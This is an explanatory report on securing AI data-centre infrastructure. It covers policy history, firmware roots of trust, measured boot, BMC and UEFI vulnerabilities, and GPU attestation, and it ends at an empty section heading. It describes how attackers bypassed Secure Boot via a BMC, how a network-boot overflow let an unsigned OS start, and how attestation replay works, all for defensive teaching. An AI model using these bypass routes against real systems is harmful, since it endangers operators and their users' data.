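# Secure-by-design principles for AI infrastructure: hardware, firmware, supply chain and runtime integrity

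## What secure by design means and what an AI data centre is made of

Secure by design is an approach to building technology in which the maker of a product, rather than its user, is mainly responsible for preventing security failures. In the more familiar arrangement, a company ships a product with weaknesses, somebody finds them, and customers install the fixes at their own expense.

For artificial intelligence, secure by design also applies to the layers beneath the chatbot that people see. An AI data centre is a building full of servers that train AI models or run them for users. Protecting one from the start means securing its chips, the low-level software that starts those chips, the software packages and model files that engineers load, and the logs and updates used to maintain it. Different companies supply nearly all of these, which makes it harder to say who "the maker" is.

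### The principles of 2023

Government policy takes its definition of secure by design from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of six other countries. A product is secure by design if its makers have built it to protect "reasonably" against intruders reaching devices, data and connected infrastructure. The agencies accepted that such products would still have vulnerabilities, and based their case on the claim that a large number of vulnerabilities trace back to a fairly small set of root causes. For example, a programming language that lets code write past the end of its allotted memory produces the same kind of flaw in product after product. A maker who moves to a language that prevents this stops producing the flaw,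 including the instances nobody has found yet.

In October 2023, CISA (2023) announced an expanded edition, which had more partner agencies and was also addressed to makers of AI systems and models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also published the text, which sets out three principles.

Manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. The agencies meant that a company should measure how often its customers suffer break-ins instead of how much it spends on security. They gave the example of a manufacturer that fixes one place where its program accepts dangerous input but leaves similar flaws elsewhere in the code, which attackers then find. A manufacturer that took ownership would fix the whole class of flaws at once.

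Makers should also embrace "radical transparency and accountability", which includes publishing complete records of the vulnerabilities in their products. The agencies warned against seeing a high number of published vulnerabilities as a bad sign, since a company that tests its code seriously will find more.

The remaining principle is leadership from the top. Security work needs the same engineers who build new features and meet early release dates, and only senior executives can decide which takes priority.

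Secure by default is a narrower idea, which the October text treats as one form of secure by design. It means that a product is safe to use out of the box, with the important protections switched on at no extra charge. The agencies compared this to seatbelts in new cars. A server's remote-management computer is secure by default if it leaves the factory with a unique password and its riskier services switched off. If its designers also built it to refuse any software update without a valid signature from the manufacturer, it is secure by design in the wider sense. A firewall that the customer later buys to keep strangers away from it is "bolted on", in the agencies' phrase. Bolted-on protection can be worth having, but every customer has to pay for it and configure it correctly, and it doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

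The agencies wrote mainly for software companies. The practices they recommended in April 2023 include using processors that check whether a program is allowed to access each piece of memory, but anyone applying the principles to a data centre has to extend them considerably.

CISA's later figures support this diagnosis. In August 2026 the agency published a review of vulnerabilities from fiscal years 2024 and 2025. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited belong to types that have appeared almost every year since 2019 on a standard list of the 25 worst software weaknesses. Three of today's ten most common types would already have met a 2007 definition of "unforgivable", meaning a well-documented mistake with an obvious line of attack and a trivial exploit. The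 figures cover software in general, not AI servers, and do not compare makers who adopted the principles with makers who did not. They are therefore poor evidence that the principles work, but decent evidence that asking makers to improve voluntarily has not been enough. Hundreds of companies signed a voluntary pledge to build safer products, and *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that the two former CISA officials who helped persuade them, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, have started their own organisation to take the work further.

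### How the idea entered AI policy

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied the argument to AI in June 2023, when its chief executive, Lindy Cameron, warned in a speech of the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems. That November, the NCSC referred to the speech when it announced joint guidelines with CISA and other agencies. In the guidelines, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published, the agencies repeat the three principles and apply them to the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems.

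The agencies also considered who the maker is. A company that offers an AI service may have built it on another company's model, a third company's data and a fourth company's cloud, and the agencies observed that users at the end of such a chain rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. They said the provider of each component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the chain. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell those users what they are accepting and how to use the component safely. This rule is workable between two companies with a contract, but it becomes weaker with each extra link because a provider can only warn about risks it knows of.

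The guidelines were advice, but in January 2026 the European standards body ETSI (2026) issued a formal standard for AI security, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover five phases, from design to the end of a system's life. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK, traces the standard to the 2023 guidelines and a British government code of practice.

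The American document that people most often connect with secure-by-design AI is the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July. Its section headed "Promote Secure-By-Design AI Technologies and Applications" is narrower than the heading suggests, because it deals with malicious inputs to AI systems and does not cover firmware, logs or patches. Its examples are data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and privacy attacks, which extract information a model should keep private. Under this section, the Department of Defense is to continue refining its existing frameworks and toolkits for responsible and generative AI, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is to publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies.

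Elsewhere in the plan, the White House called for new technical standards for high-security data centres that could resist attacks by the most capable states, roughly what specialists call Security Level 5 (SL5). It wanted the domestic AI computing stack free of technology from foreign adversaries, and it proposed exploring ways to verify where exported chips are. In a passage on critical infrastructure, it also asked for AI systems equipped to detect shifts in performance and signs of attack.

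*What the US AI Action Plan Means for Export Controls* (2025), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, says the plan's call for secure-by-design standards includes a longer and more concrete list of measures: tamper-resistant firmware, encryption of data in transit, thorough audit logs, integrity checks on running systems, automatic patching, traceable hardware, and proof that nobody has corrupted the supply chain or the data pipeline. The list is a sensible inventory of what it takes to protect AI infrastructure, but it is wrong as a summary of what the White House required in its secure-by-design passage. Alvarez & Marsal also sells help with building "secure-by-design" computing systems that satisfy US export authorisations, so it has an interest in a demanding reading.

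Official ambitions have since widened. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the US administration committed itself to securing the full AI stack, from data centres to models, in its March 2026 cyber strategy. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries.

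### One AI server, from chip to model file

A cloud company or AI developer typically buys its servers from a firm such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds them with parts and code from many other suppliers. An intruder gains something different by compromising each layer of this hardware and software.

The accelerator, often a graphics processing unit (GPU), is the chip that does most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA and AMD sell accelerators, Google and Amazon design their own, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. A common server design holds eight accelerators. While a model runs, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are held in the accelerator's memory, along with whatever users have typed. Someone who controls the accelerator can copy both, or change the model's answers by altering the arithmetic.

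The host processor, from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, does the server's general work. It starts jobs, reads files from storage and sends tasks to the accelerators. Whoever controls it also controls the ordinary programs on the machine and what the accelerators receive.

The main board also holds a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators use it to switch the server on and off or reinstall the server's software remotely, and it keeps running while the server is off. The Taiwanese firm ASPEED makes many of the chips. Their code comes from the firmware company AMI, the open-source project OpenBMC, or server makers themselves. An intruder on the BMC has the powers of a technician standing at the machine, and security software on the main processor does not normally monitor the BMC.

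The network card connects the server to thousands of others. Makers include NVIDIA, Broadcom and Intel, and the more complex cards have their own processors and operating system. In AI clusters, the card often transfers data directly to and from accelerator memory, bypassing the host processor to save time. An attacker who controls the card may therefore be able to read or change the traffic between machines. During training, this traffic includes the gradients, or corrections to the model, that accelerators send each other.

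All these devices contain firmware, the low-level software that starts them and controls their hardware. Chip makers write most of it for their own products, while specialists such as AMI and Insyde supply much of the start-up code for the main board. Because firmware runs before any other software, malicious firmware can interfere with every program that loads later. It can also survive a complete wipe of the disks.

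The operating system comes next, and it is almost always a version of Linux, which volunteers and company engineers write and firms such as Canonical and Red Hat package. The operating system controls which programs may use which memory, files and devices, so an intruder with full control of it can normally read all of them and hide the traces. It communicates with the accelerator through a driver, which is software supplied by the accelerator's maker. The driver usually runs with the operating system's privileges, so a flaw in it can let an ordinary user's program take control of the whole machine.

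Applications usually run inside containers. A container bundles a program with the software libraries it needs and keeps it apart from other programs on the same server, though they all share one operating system. Container tools such as Docker and Kubernetes are largely open source, and the libraries inside a single container may come from hundreds of authors. A malicious library can reach whatever its container can reach, which commonly includes the model and the users' data. If it breaks out of the container, it can also reach other containers on the server.

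The last component is the model file, which holds the weights. The AI developer makes this file or downloads it from someone else. An attacker who alters the weights can change how the model behaves, and some file formats can carry code that the computer runs when it opens the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore advise developers to treat imported weights as untrusted third-party code and to open them in isolation.

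Each layer relies on those beneath it. A security program gets its list of running processes from the operating system, and a compromised operating system can leave malicious processes off that list. Compromised firmware can likewise give the operating system false information. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes how the firmware-security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, demonstrated that compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. The BMC and the network card are separate computers that sit beside the main processor and can bypass it, so a defender who has secured everything from the operating system upwards may still have left both unprotected.

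### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Most of the defences against this problem come down to checking that a piece of code or data is the one its maker produced.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a function that turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. The same data always give the same hash, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file containing only the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter changes a single bit of the file, and the hash then begins 185f8db3.

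A hash alone offers limited protection, because an intruder who can replace a file on a website can probably also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature avoids this problem by using a pair of numbers, a private key that the publisher keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have.

Suppose, to keep the sums small, that the hash is only that last digit, 4. The publisher's private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both work with the number 33. To sign the file, the publisher raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone who receives the file can raise 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divide by 33 and find a remainder of 4. This matches the digit for "hello", but the digit for "Hello" is 9, so a checker would reject the altered file. Real systems of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long,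 because 33 is easy to factor into 3 times 11, and anyone who knows those factors can work out the private key.

The recipient still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company, person or device. Here, an authority whose own public key the recipient already holds would sign a statement that the key 3, with the number 33, belongs to the publisher. That authority may have a certificate from another authority. The chain has to stop at a key the recipient trusts without further proof, and in a server the manufacturer often fixes that key, or its hash, in the silicon.

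A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes. An old version of a program with a well-known vulnerability still has a valid signature, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything.

### What there is to protect

Security engineers usually speak of three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when its users need it. *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist from the American research organisation RAND, applies all three to algorithms, computing equipment, data and the people with privileged access. For instance, encrypting stored data keeps it confidential, and backups that nobody can rewrite protect the integrity of logs.

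The aims can conflict. For example, a server that does not start because one signature check fails protects its integrity but is unavailable.

All this applies to any data centre, but the stakes are higher for AI, most obviously because of the model weights. Producing them can require very large spending on research and computing, yet they fit in a file. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. The thief then needs hardware to run the model, but does not have to repeat the training. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) identifies concentrated sensitive data, export-controlled chips, and control systems that an adversary could manipulate as other targets. An attack on the systems that run power and cooling, for example, threatens availability without touching a server.

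AI clusters are also often shared. A cloud company may rent the same machine to one customer this week and another the next, and wiping the disks in between does not remove malicious code that the first customer left in the firmware. Because there are few suppliers, a flaw in one widely used management controller or accelerator driver is present in many data centres at once, and operators cannot easily switch.

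Finally, training a large model can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and they usually all have to stay synchronised. If each of 10,000 accelerators breaks down once every 1,000 days on average, a job that uses all of them has ten breakdowns a day. Operators cope by saving their progress at intervals and restarting from the last saved copy. With so many ordinary faults, a deliberate one is easier to overlook. Every restart also wastes expensive computing time, which gives operators a reason to delay any security update that requires one.

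## Hardened firmware: start-up checks, roots of trust and recovery

A server checks its firmware when it restarts, but restarting costs an AI operator money. The checks run in a fixed order, starting with code that nobody can change and ending with the operating system.

### From power-on to operating system

The first instructions a chip runs come from read-only memory (ROM), which the manufacturer forms in the silicon and which nobody, including the manufacturer, can alter afterwards. The factory also stores a hash of the manufacturer's public key in fuses that can be set only once. The ROM code and the fuses form the root of trust, the small base on which all later checks depend.

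The ROM code copies the first piece of replaceable firmware from a flash memory chip. This firmware comes with a public key and a signature. The ROM code hashes the key and compares the result with the value stored in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature, and it runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.

That firmware checks the next piece in the same way. On most servers the later stages are UEFI firmware, which sets up the memory, finds the disks and network cards, and looks for an operating system. It holds a list of acceptable keys and another of programs to reject even if their signatures are valid. It checks the bootloader, a small program that then checks and loads the core of Linux. Engineers call the whole chain secure boot, but "Secure Boot" with capitals is a UEFI feature that covers only the last part, from the UEFI firmware to the operating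 system.

The accelerators, network cards and BMC each start from their own firmware, so a well-protected server runs many of these chains side by side.

Secure boot gives only a yes or a no, and does not tell the operator which of several validly signed versions ran. Measured boot keeps that record. Before a stage starts the next one, it hashes the next stage's code and sends the hash to a register in a security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. Until the next restart, it can only ask the chip to apply one rule, in which H is the hash function:

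new register = H(old register followed by H(code))

Suppose three stages have the hashes 12, 45 and 30, and H divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00. Appending the first hash gives 0012, which leaves 12. Appending the second to that gives 1245, which leaves 81, and appending the third gives 8130, which leaves 79. Anyone who knows the correct code can repeat the calculation and expect 79.

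If an intruder changes the second stage so that its hash is 50, the register goes from 12 to 86, and the unchanged third stage then takes it to 94. If the intruder instead swaps the second and third stages, the register goes from 12 to 66 and then to 49. The order matters because a check must run before the program it examines.

An intruder who had changed the second stage could defeat this toy function by finding a third stage with the hash 15, because 8615 also leaves a remainder of 79. With SHA-256, such a search is impractical. Even then, the register is useful only if someone compares its value with the correct one, usually on another computer that receives a signed copy from the server.

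### Protect, detect and recover

Halting start-up when a firmware signature is invalid keeps malicious firmware from running, but it leaves the operator with a server that won't start. The *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted in 2017, describe how makers can protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any changes that get through, and recover from them.

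A device protects its firmware by accepting only updates with valid signatures and blocking every other way of writing to the firmware's memory. It detects damage by checking the firmware before running it, and recovers by restoring a good copy from somewhere the damaged firmware could not reach.

On Intel servers, signed updates and the BIOS Guard feature provide protection, while Boot Guard provides detection, according to the technical guide *Signed Recovery*. EDK II, the open-source code on which most makers base their UEFI firmware, also checks the signature on the recovery copy. Without that check, an intruder could deliberately damage the main copy so that the server would install a tampered recovery copy.

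AMI summarises NIST's scheme as three grades. A "Protected" platform resists unauthorised changes but may be unable to repair itself fully. A "Recoverable" platform can detect corruption and repair it, and a "Resilient" one meets all the guidelines. A server earns a grade only if every critical device in it reaches that grade, so hardening the main processor's firmware is not enough if the BMC's is neglected.

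### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Chip makers have built their own roots of trust, some of them proprietary, so a cloud company that buys from ten suppliers may have ten designs to assess. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA established Caliptra, an open-source design that any maker can build into a chip. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft announcement (Bryankel, 2025), reports that the complete design has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. That is tiny compared with an AI accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors, so chip area is a weak reason for leaving Caliptra out.

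The design's specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, sets out a start-up sequence in which Caliptra is among the first parts of the chip to start. Its ROM code authenticates, measures and starts Caliptra's own firmware. Each piece of the chip's other firmware must then give Caliptra a measurement of the next piece before running it. The ROM can hold eight measurements taken before Caliptra's firmware is running. If a chip exceeds that number, it must switch off attestation until the next full restart, because the record would have a gap.

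Caliptra sits inside the chip because a separate security chip on the main board has exposed wiring, where someone with physical access and reasonable skill can insert a device to defeat the security chip's checks. A circuit inside the processor is much harder to reach, though the specification does not cover defenses against an attacker who opens the chip's package.

The first version of Caliptra handled identity and measurement and left recovery to other parts of the server. Version 2 can also receive firmware from outside, typically from a component like the BMC, and checks its signature before running it. An intruder who controlled the BMC could therefore withhold the firmware but could not substitute a version without a valid signature.

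Evidence of adoption comes mainly from Caliptra's founders. A Google executive told Dark Reading that the company was putting Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to include it in processors, accelerators, BMCs and storage drives. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no products. Microsoft commissioned an outside security assessment of version 0.9, described in NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023).

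### What data-centre buyers require

Cloud companies have written many of these protections into shared requirements for their suppliers through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops open designs for data-centre hardware. An early OCP plan was to award bronze, silver and gold security badges from 2021. Bronze required secure boot and attestation, and silver added recovery.

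Data-centre companies were also paying for private audits of the same devices, and each audit typically reassured only the company that ordered it. Microsoft and Google worked with OCP to replace these audits with a common procedure, S.A.F.E., which OCP launched in 2023. A device maker chooses an approved reviewer, who starts from a description of the likely threats and examines the design and code. The maker fixes what the reviewer finds, and OCP publishes a short report. NCC Group, which carries out such reviews, cautions that the report shows only that a standardised review took place.

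OCP added the missing criteria in January 2026. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, set out version 1.0 of a scheme called S.O.L.I.D., and its main demands on firmware follow the protect, detect and recover pattern:

- The maker signs all production firmware with an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, and the device checks the signature before installing the firmware and again before running it.
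- Once the server has started, nothing can write to the firmware, so an intruder in the operating system cannot plant code there.
- A root of trust measures the firmware, its settings and any debugging mode.
- The operator can restore every piece of firmware remotely. Otherwise an attacker could disable a whole fleet, and technicians would have to repair it one machine at a time.

Settings are on the list because they decide what starts and how. In an advisory on a weakness in UEFI firmware from AMI and others, Sarvepalli (2026) recommended monitoring boot settings for unauthorised changes. Hummel also requires temperature and power limits in hardware, since an intruder who could override a software limit might physically destroy the machine.

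Hummel also requires a server to have a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra, because a component built mainly for security is a safer anchor than a more complex one such as a BMC.

The scheme leaves buyers much discretion. A product with known vulnerabilities can still be acceptable if the buyer can contain them, and Hummel asks suppliers to follow the spirit of the requirements rather than tick boxes. This makes sense for a cloud company with its own security engineers, but a smaller buyer may struggle to judge which gaps matter. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* predicts that the two schemes will become the default for ordinary corporate purchasing too. The article advertises a review service from the test-equipment company Keysight, so the prediction is partly marketing. Tetrel, which also sells reviews, presents S.A.F.E.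 in *Open Compute Project* as a way to meet the security requirements of the largest cloud companies.

OCP's work is moving from firmware to encryption keys. In October 2026, Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle formed an OCP working group to write an open specification for a security module inside each server, according to Design & Reuse's *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group*. Most servers now fetch keys from a separate module over the network or manage them in software, which exposes them to theft.

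### Why the BMC is the weak point

A BMC can replace a server's firmware and change its start-up settings, so it needs stronger protection than the server. In practice, its protection has often been weaker.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits for a BMC firmware package that is common in data centres. The company's security researchers had no source code, so they reverse-engineered a copy of the firmware.

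The login system still leaked password hashes to anyone who knew a valid username, a problem researchers had identified in 2013. Attackers could find valid usernames from small differences in response time. The BMC encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys beside them. A memory overflow during login also let an attacker run code without a password.

That exploit was fairly easy to write because the firmware lacked protections that ordinary operating systems have had for years. For example, it did not load programs at unpredictable addresses or prevent the processor from running data as code. S.O.L.I.D. requires both protections wherever they apply. They make flaws much harder to exploit but do not remove them. Turning on these protections often requires little more than a change in build settings.

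From the BMC, the researchers could also write to the flash memory that holds the main server's firmware settings, and confirmed that this let them switch Secure Boot off. Secure Boot's signature checks therefore offer little protection if an attacker controls the BMC. AMI, which supplied the firmware, issued fixes to its customers across the industry, and NVIDIA published its own notices so that its customers could act sooner. NVIDIA also advises operators to keep BMCs on an isolated network and never expose them to the internet.

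In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware. The firmware's remote-management interface determined whether a request came from inside the server by checking a value that the sender could set, so an outsider could skip the login. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium confirmed it in machines including the HPE Cray XD670, an AI server with eight accelerators, and found more than 1,000 potentially exposed servers on the internet.

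AMI had released a fix to server makers that month, but each maker had to build it into firmware for its own models, and operators had to take servers offline to install it. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw to appear there.

### The UEFI flaw of October 2026

UEFI firmware has a similar supply chain, as CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in EDK II, has shown. The flaw is in the code that lets a server load its operating system over the network, which companies routinely do when they set up or reinstall many machines at once. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that oversized error messages can overflow a fixed-size area of memory. An attacker needs no password but has to reach the server while it is booting from the network. The attack reliably crashes the start-up, and an attacker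 who knows the exact firmware version can also run code.

In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to change the running firmware's signature checks. The server then started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on.

Measured boot would not necessarily have caught this, because the attack altered the UEFI firmware only in memory, after the previous stage had measured it. Firmware under an attacker's control could then send the register the hash of the genuine operating system while starting a different one, and the final value would look correct.

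The maintainers of EDK II rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) notes that nearly all major server makers use the code, though only machines that boot over a network are exposed. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported no known attacks in the wild as of 2 December, but exploit code was already public.

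EDK II received the fix on 15 October, a week before the public advisory. HPE's corrected firmware is dated 11 to 13 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Other manufacturers were still preparing their fixes in December, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

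Anyone could have read the faulty code since 2008. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the flaw survived four revisions of the code by maintainers, as well as security audits and automated testing. In January 2024 the security company Quarkslab disclosed nine other flaws in the same networking package after what it called a "cursory inspection", SecurityWeek reported. The package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. Publishing source code lets outsiders examine it, which is part of the argument for Caliptra, but it does not guarantee that anyone will take responsibility for what they find. Google's Gemini-based system found the 2008 flaw in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in September.

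### Memory-safe firmware

The EDK II flaw and the BMC login overflow are both memory errors that a change of programming language can prevent. Most firmware is written in C, which lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Rust, a memory-safe language, prevents this mainly by checking the limits while the program runs. Its checks before the program runs mostly catch other memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it. Low-level code sometimes needs some checks switched off, but programmers do this in marked sections, so reviewers can find the code that needs closer inspection.

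The best evidence comes from Google's Android, where memory errors made up 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019. Google then began writing much of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and in November 2025 it reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The yearly number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, which suggests that the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 in its older C and C++ code.

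Those figures are for phone software from a company with a large engineering budget. Server firmware is harder to change because makers adapt shared code to many different boards, and a mistake in a rewrite can stop a server from starting. Somebody also has to pay for the work, and even a package as widely used as EDK II's networking code has no maintainer.

Google left most of Android's old code in place, however, and concentrated on new code, reasoning that old code becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws. An 18-year-old flaw in EDK II suggests that this works less well when few people are looking. For firmware, a better plan may be to write new components in Rust and also replace old code that handles untrusted data, such as network and login code. The choice is easier for projects that start from scratch. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, according to CHIPS Alliance's design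 presentation, *Caliptra* (2025).

Rust would not have prevented the MegaRAC flaw, because the program ran as written and the mistake was in what its developers chose to trust.

### Stolen keys, old programs and faulty ROMs

Even a perfect signature check fails to protect a device if the private key leaks. In 2024 the firmware-security company Binarly found that hundreds of device models, from makers including Dell, Intel and Supermicro, had shipped with Secure Boot relying on test keys. AMI had supplied these keys as samples, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one key had already leaked online, and anyone who had it could get malicious start-up code past Secure Boot on devices that used that key.

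A firmware update can replace UEFI keys of this kind. A key whose hash is in a chip's fuses is much harder to replace, so some designs require two signatures. The manufacturer and the device's owner both sign Caliptra's firmware. A chip can hold the hash of the owner's key in its fuses and reject firmware that lacks either signature, so a thief would need to steal keys from two organisations. S.O.L.I.D. recommends this arrangement but does not require it.

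Signed programs can also have flaws. In July 2026 researchers identified almost a dozen vulnerable "shims", small signed programs that let Linux start under Secure Boot (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts find attackers can exploit decades-old UEFI flaws*). An attacker could copy one of these shims to a machine that had never used it, and the machine would accept the signature. Adding the shims to the list of rejected programs blocks them, but only on machines that receive the new list, and a server that still depends on an old shim may then fail to start.

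A fault in the ROM is worse, because no update can rewrite it. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. NVIDIA could correct the ROM in new chips, but not in the millions of consoles already sold. An attacker with physical access may also be able to make a correctly written ROM skip a signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage or clock at that moment. Caliptra's specification calls for repeating critical decisions and monitoring for such interference.

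Some chips let the maker patch the ROM's behaviour by setting extra fuses. S.O.L.I.D. requires makers to disable ROM patching permanently in production machines, because an attacker could use it to bypass secure boot. As a result, a maker who later finds a fault in the ROM may have to replace the chip.

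## Attestation and confidential computing: proving what code is running

A customer who rents a remote server cannot directly read the register where measured boot records its measurements, and may not trust the operator who can. With remote attestation, the server's security hardware signs a statement of its identity and those measurements, and the customer's own computer checks it.

Attestation usually accompanies confidential computing, which runs the customer's work in memory that the operator's administrators cannot read. Isolated memory gives little protection if the program inside it is malicious, so the customer also needs a signed statement of which program is running. That statement would do little to protect the data if an administrator could copy it afterwards.

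### One attestation exchange

Suppose a hospital wants to run a diagnostic model on patient records using a rented server. It encrypts the model and the records before sending them to the cloud, and keeps the decryption key on its own computer, which acts as the verifier. The verifier releases the key only if the server passes every check.

The verifier first sends the server a random number that it has never used before, say 5183. The server's security hardware puts 5183 into a report together with its measurements, signs the report and sends it back. The new number prevents replay, in which a dishonest operator records a genuine report on Monday, installs malicious firmware on Tuesday and sends Monday's report again. The verifier would reject that report because it contains Monday's number.

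Next the verifier checks who signed. An operator could write a program that imitates a server and reports the expected measurements, so the signature has to come from a key that the manufacturer vouches for. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) traces how this works on the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each chip at the factory, and the GPU combines it with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs reports. A chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of the last certificate, NVIDIA's root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.

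A genuine chip can still run the wrong code, so the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the correct code would produce. An H100 report contains 64 measurement records, and NVIDIA publishes signed files of acceptable values for its drivers and firmware. The GPU fails attestation if there is a single mismatch.

Outdated firmware can pass this comparison, because an old version has reference values too. The hospital addresses this with a policy, a set of rules such as a minimum version and no debugging mode. In February 2025, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the updatable code that controls a processor's internal workings. An administrator could load malicious microcode and expose a customer's data. AMD made its fix visible in the attestation report, so a customer's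 policy can refuse any server that lacks it.

The verifier releases the decryption key only after these checks, and it must make sure the key reaches the machine it checked. Otherwise an operator could pass the number 5183 to an uncompromised server elsewhere, return that server's answer and collect the key. To prevent this, the server usually creates a new key pair inside its protected memory and includes the public key in the signed report. The verifier encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so only the attested machine can recover it.

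Every firmware update changes the hashes, so a hospital has to keep its reference values current. Without the new values it will reject a good server, and if it never removes old ones it will keep accepting code with known flaws.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

Cloud companies normally use a control program called a hypervisor to divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor can ordinarily read everything in these virtual machines. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Intel's older SGX protects a smaller area, called an enclave, within a single program. Engineers call any such protected area a trusted execution environment.

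Most of an AI model's computation runs on the GPU, which can only compute on unencrypted data. The H100's confidential mode blocks the host from reading a protected region of GPU memory and most of the GPU's control registers. To test this, Gu and colleagues tried to read the whole register space from the host, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA has not published what these registers do, and the researchers called on the company to explain why they need to remain readable.

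Data must also travel between the processor and the GPU over a connection that the operator could tap. At startup, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 separate keys for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine encrypts the data and writes them to ordinary memory, and the GPU reads them and decrypts them inside its protected region.

Gu and colleagues found that this hides the content of the traffic but leaves some of the bookkeeping for commands readable and changeable. A hostile operator could therefore follow the commands' progress and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. How long larger transfers took also revealed something about their size. The researchers could not assess the main path for AI programs because NVIDIA has not released the source code. They reported their findings to the company.

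The customer now needs attestation for two chips, usually from different manufacturers. In the arrangement Gu and colleagues describe, a verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU's report and then puts the GPU into service. The hospital checks the processor's report, which has to cover that verifier program. Its confidence in the GPU therefore depends on the processor's report being true.

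Large models need several GPUs, so the links between them need protection too. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues used did not support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they tested one GPU at a time. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same server. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on up to eight Blackwell GPUs with NVLink encrypted.

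NVIDIA's confidential mode slows traffic between servers because it blocks the usual direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory. The data must instead go through the host processors at both ends, over a much slower encrypted path. This matters a great deal for training runs on thousands of GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown. A new standard called TDISP would bring the network card inside the protected area and restore the direct route, but the system they tested did not yet support it.

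### What is on sale and how much it slows things down

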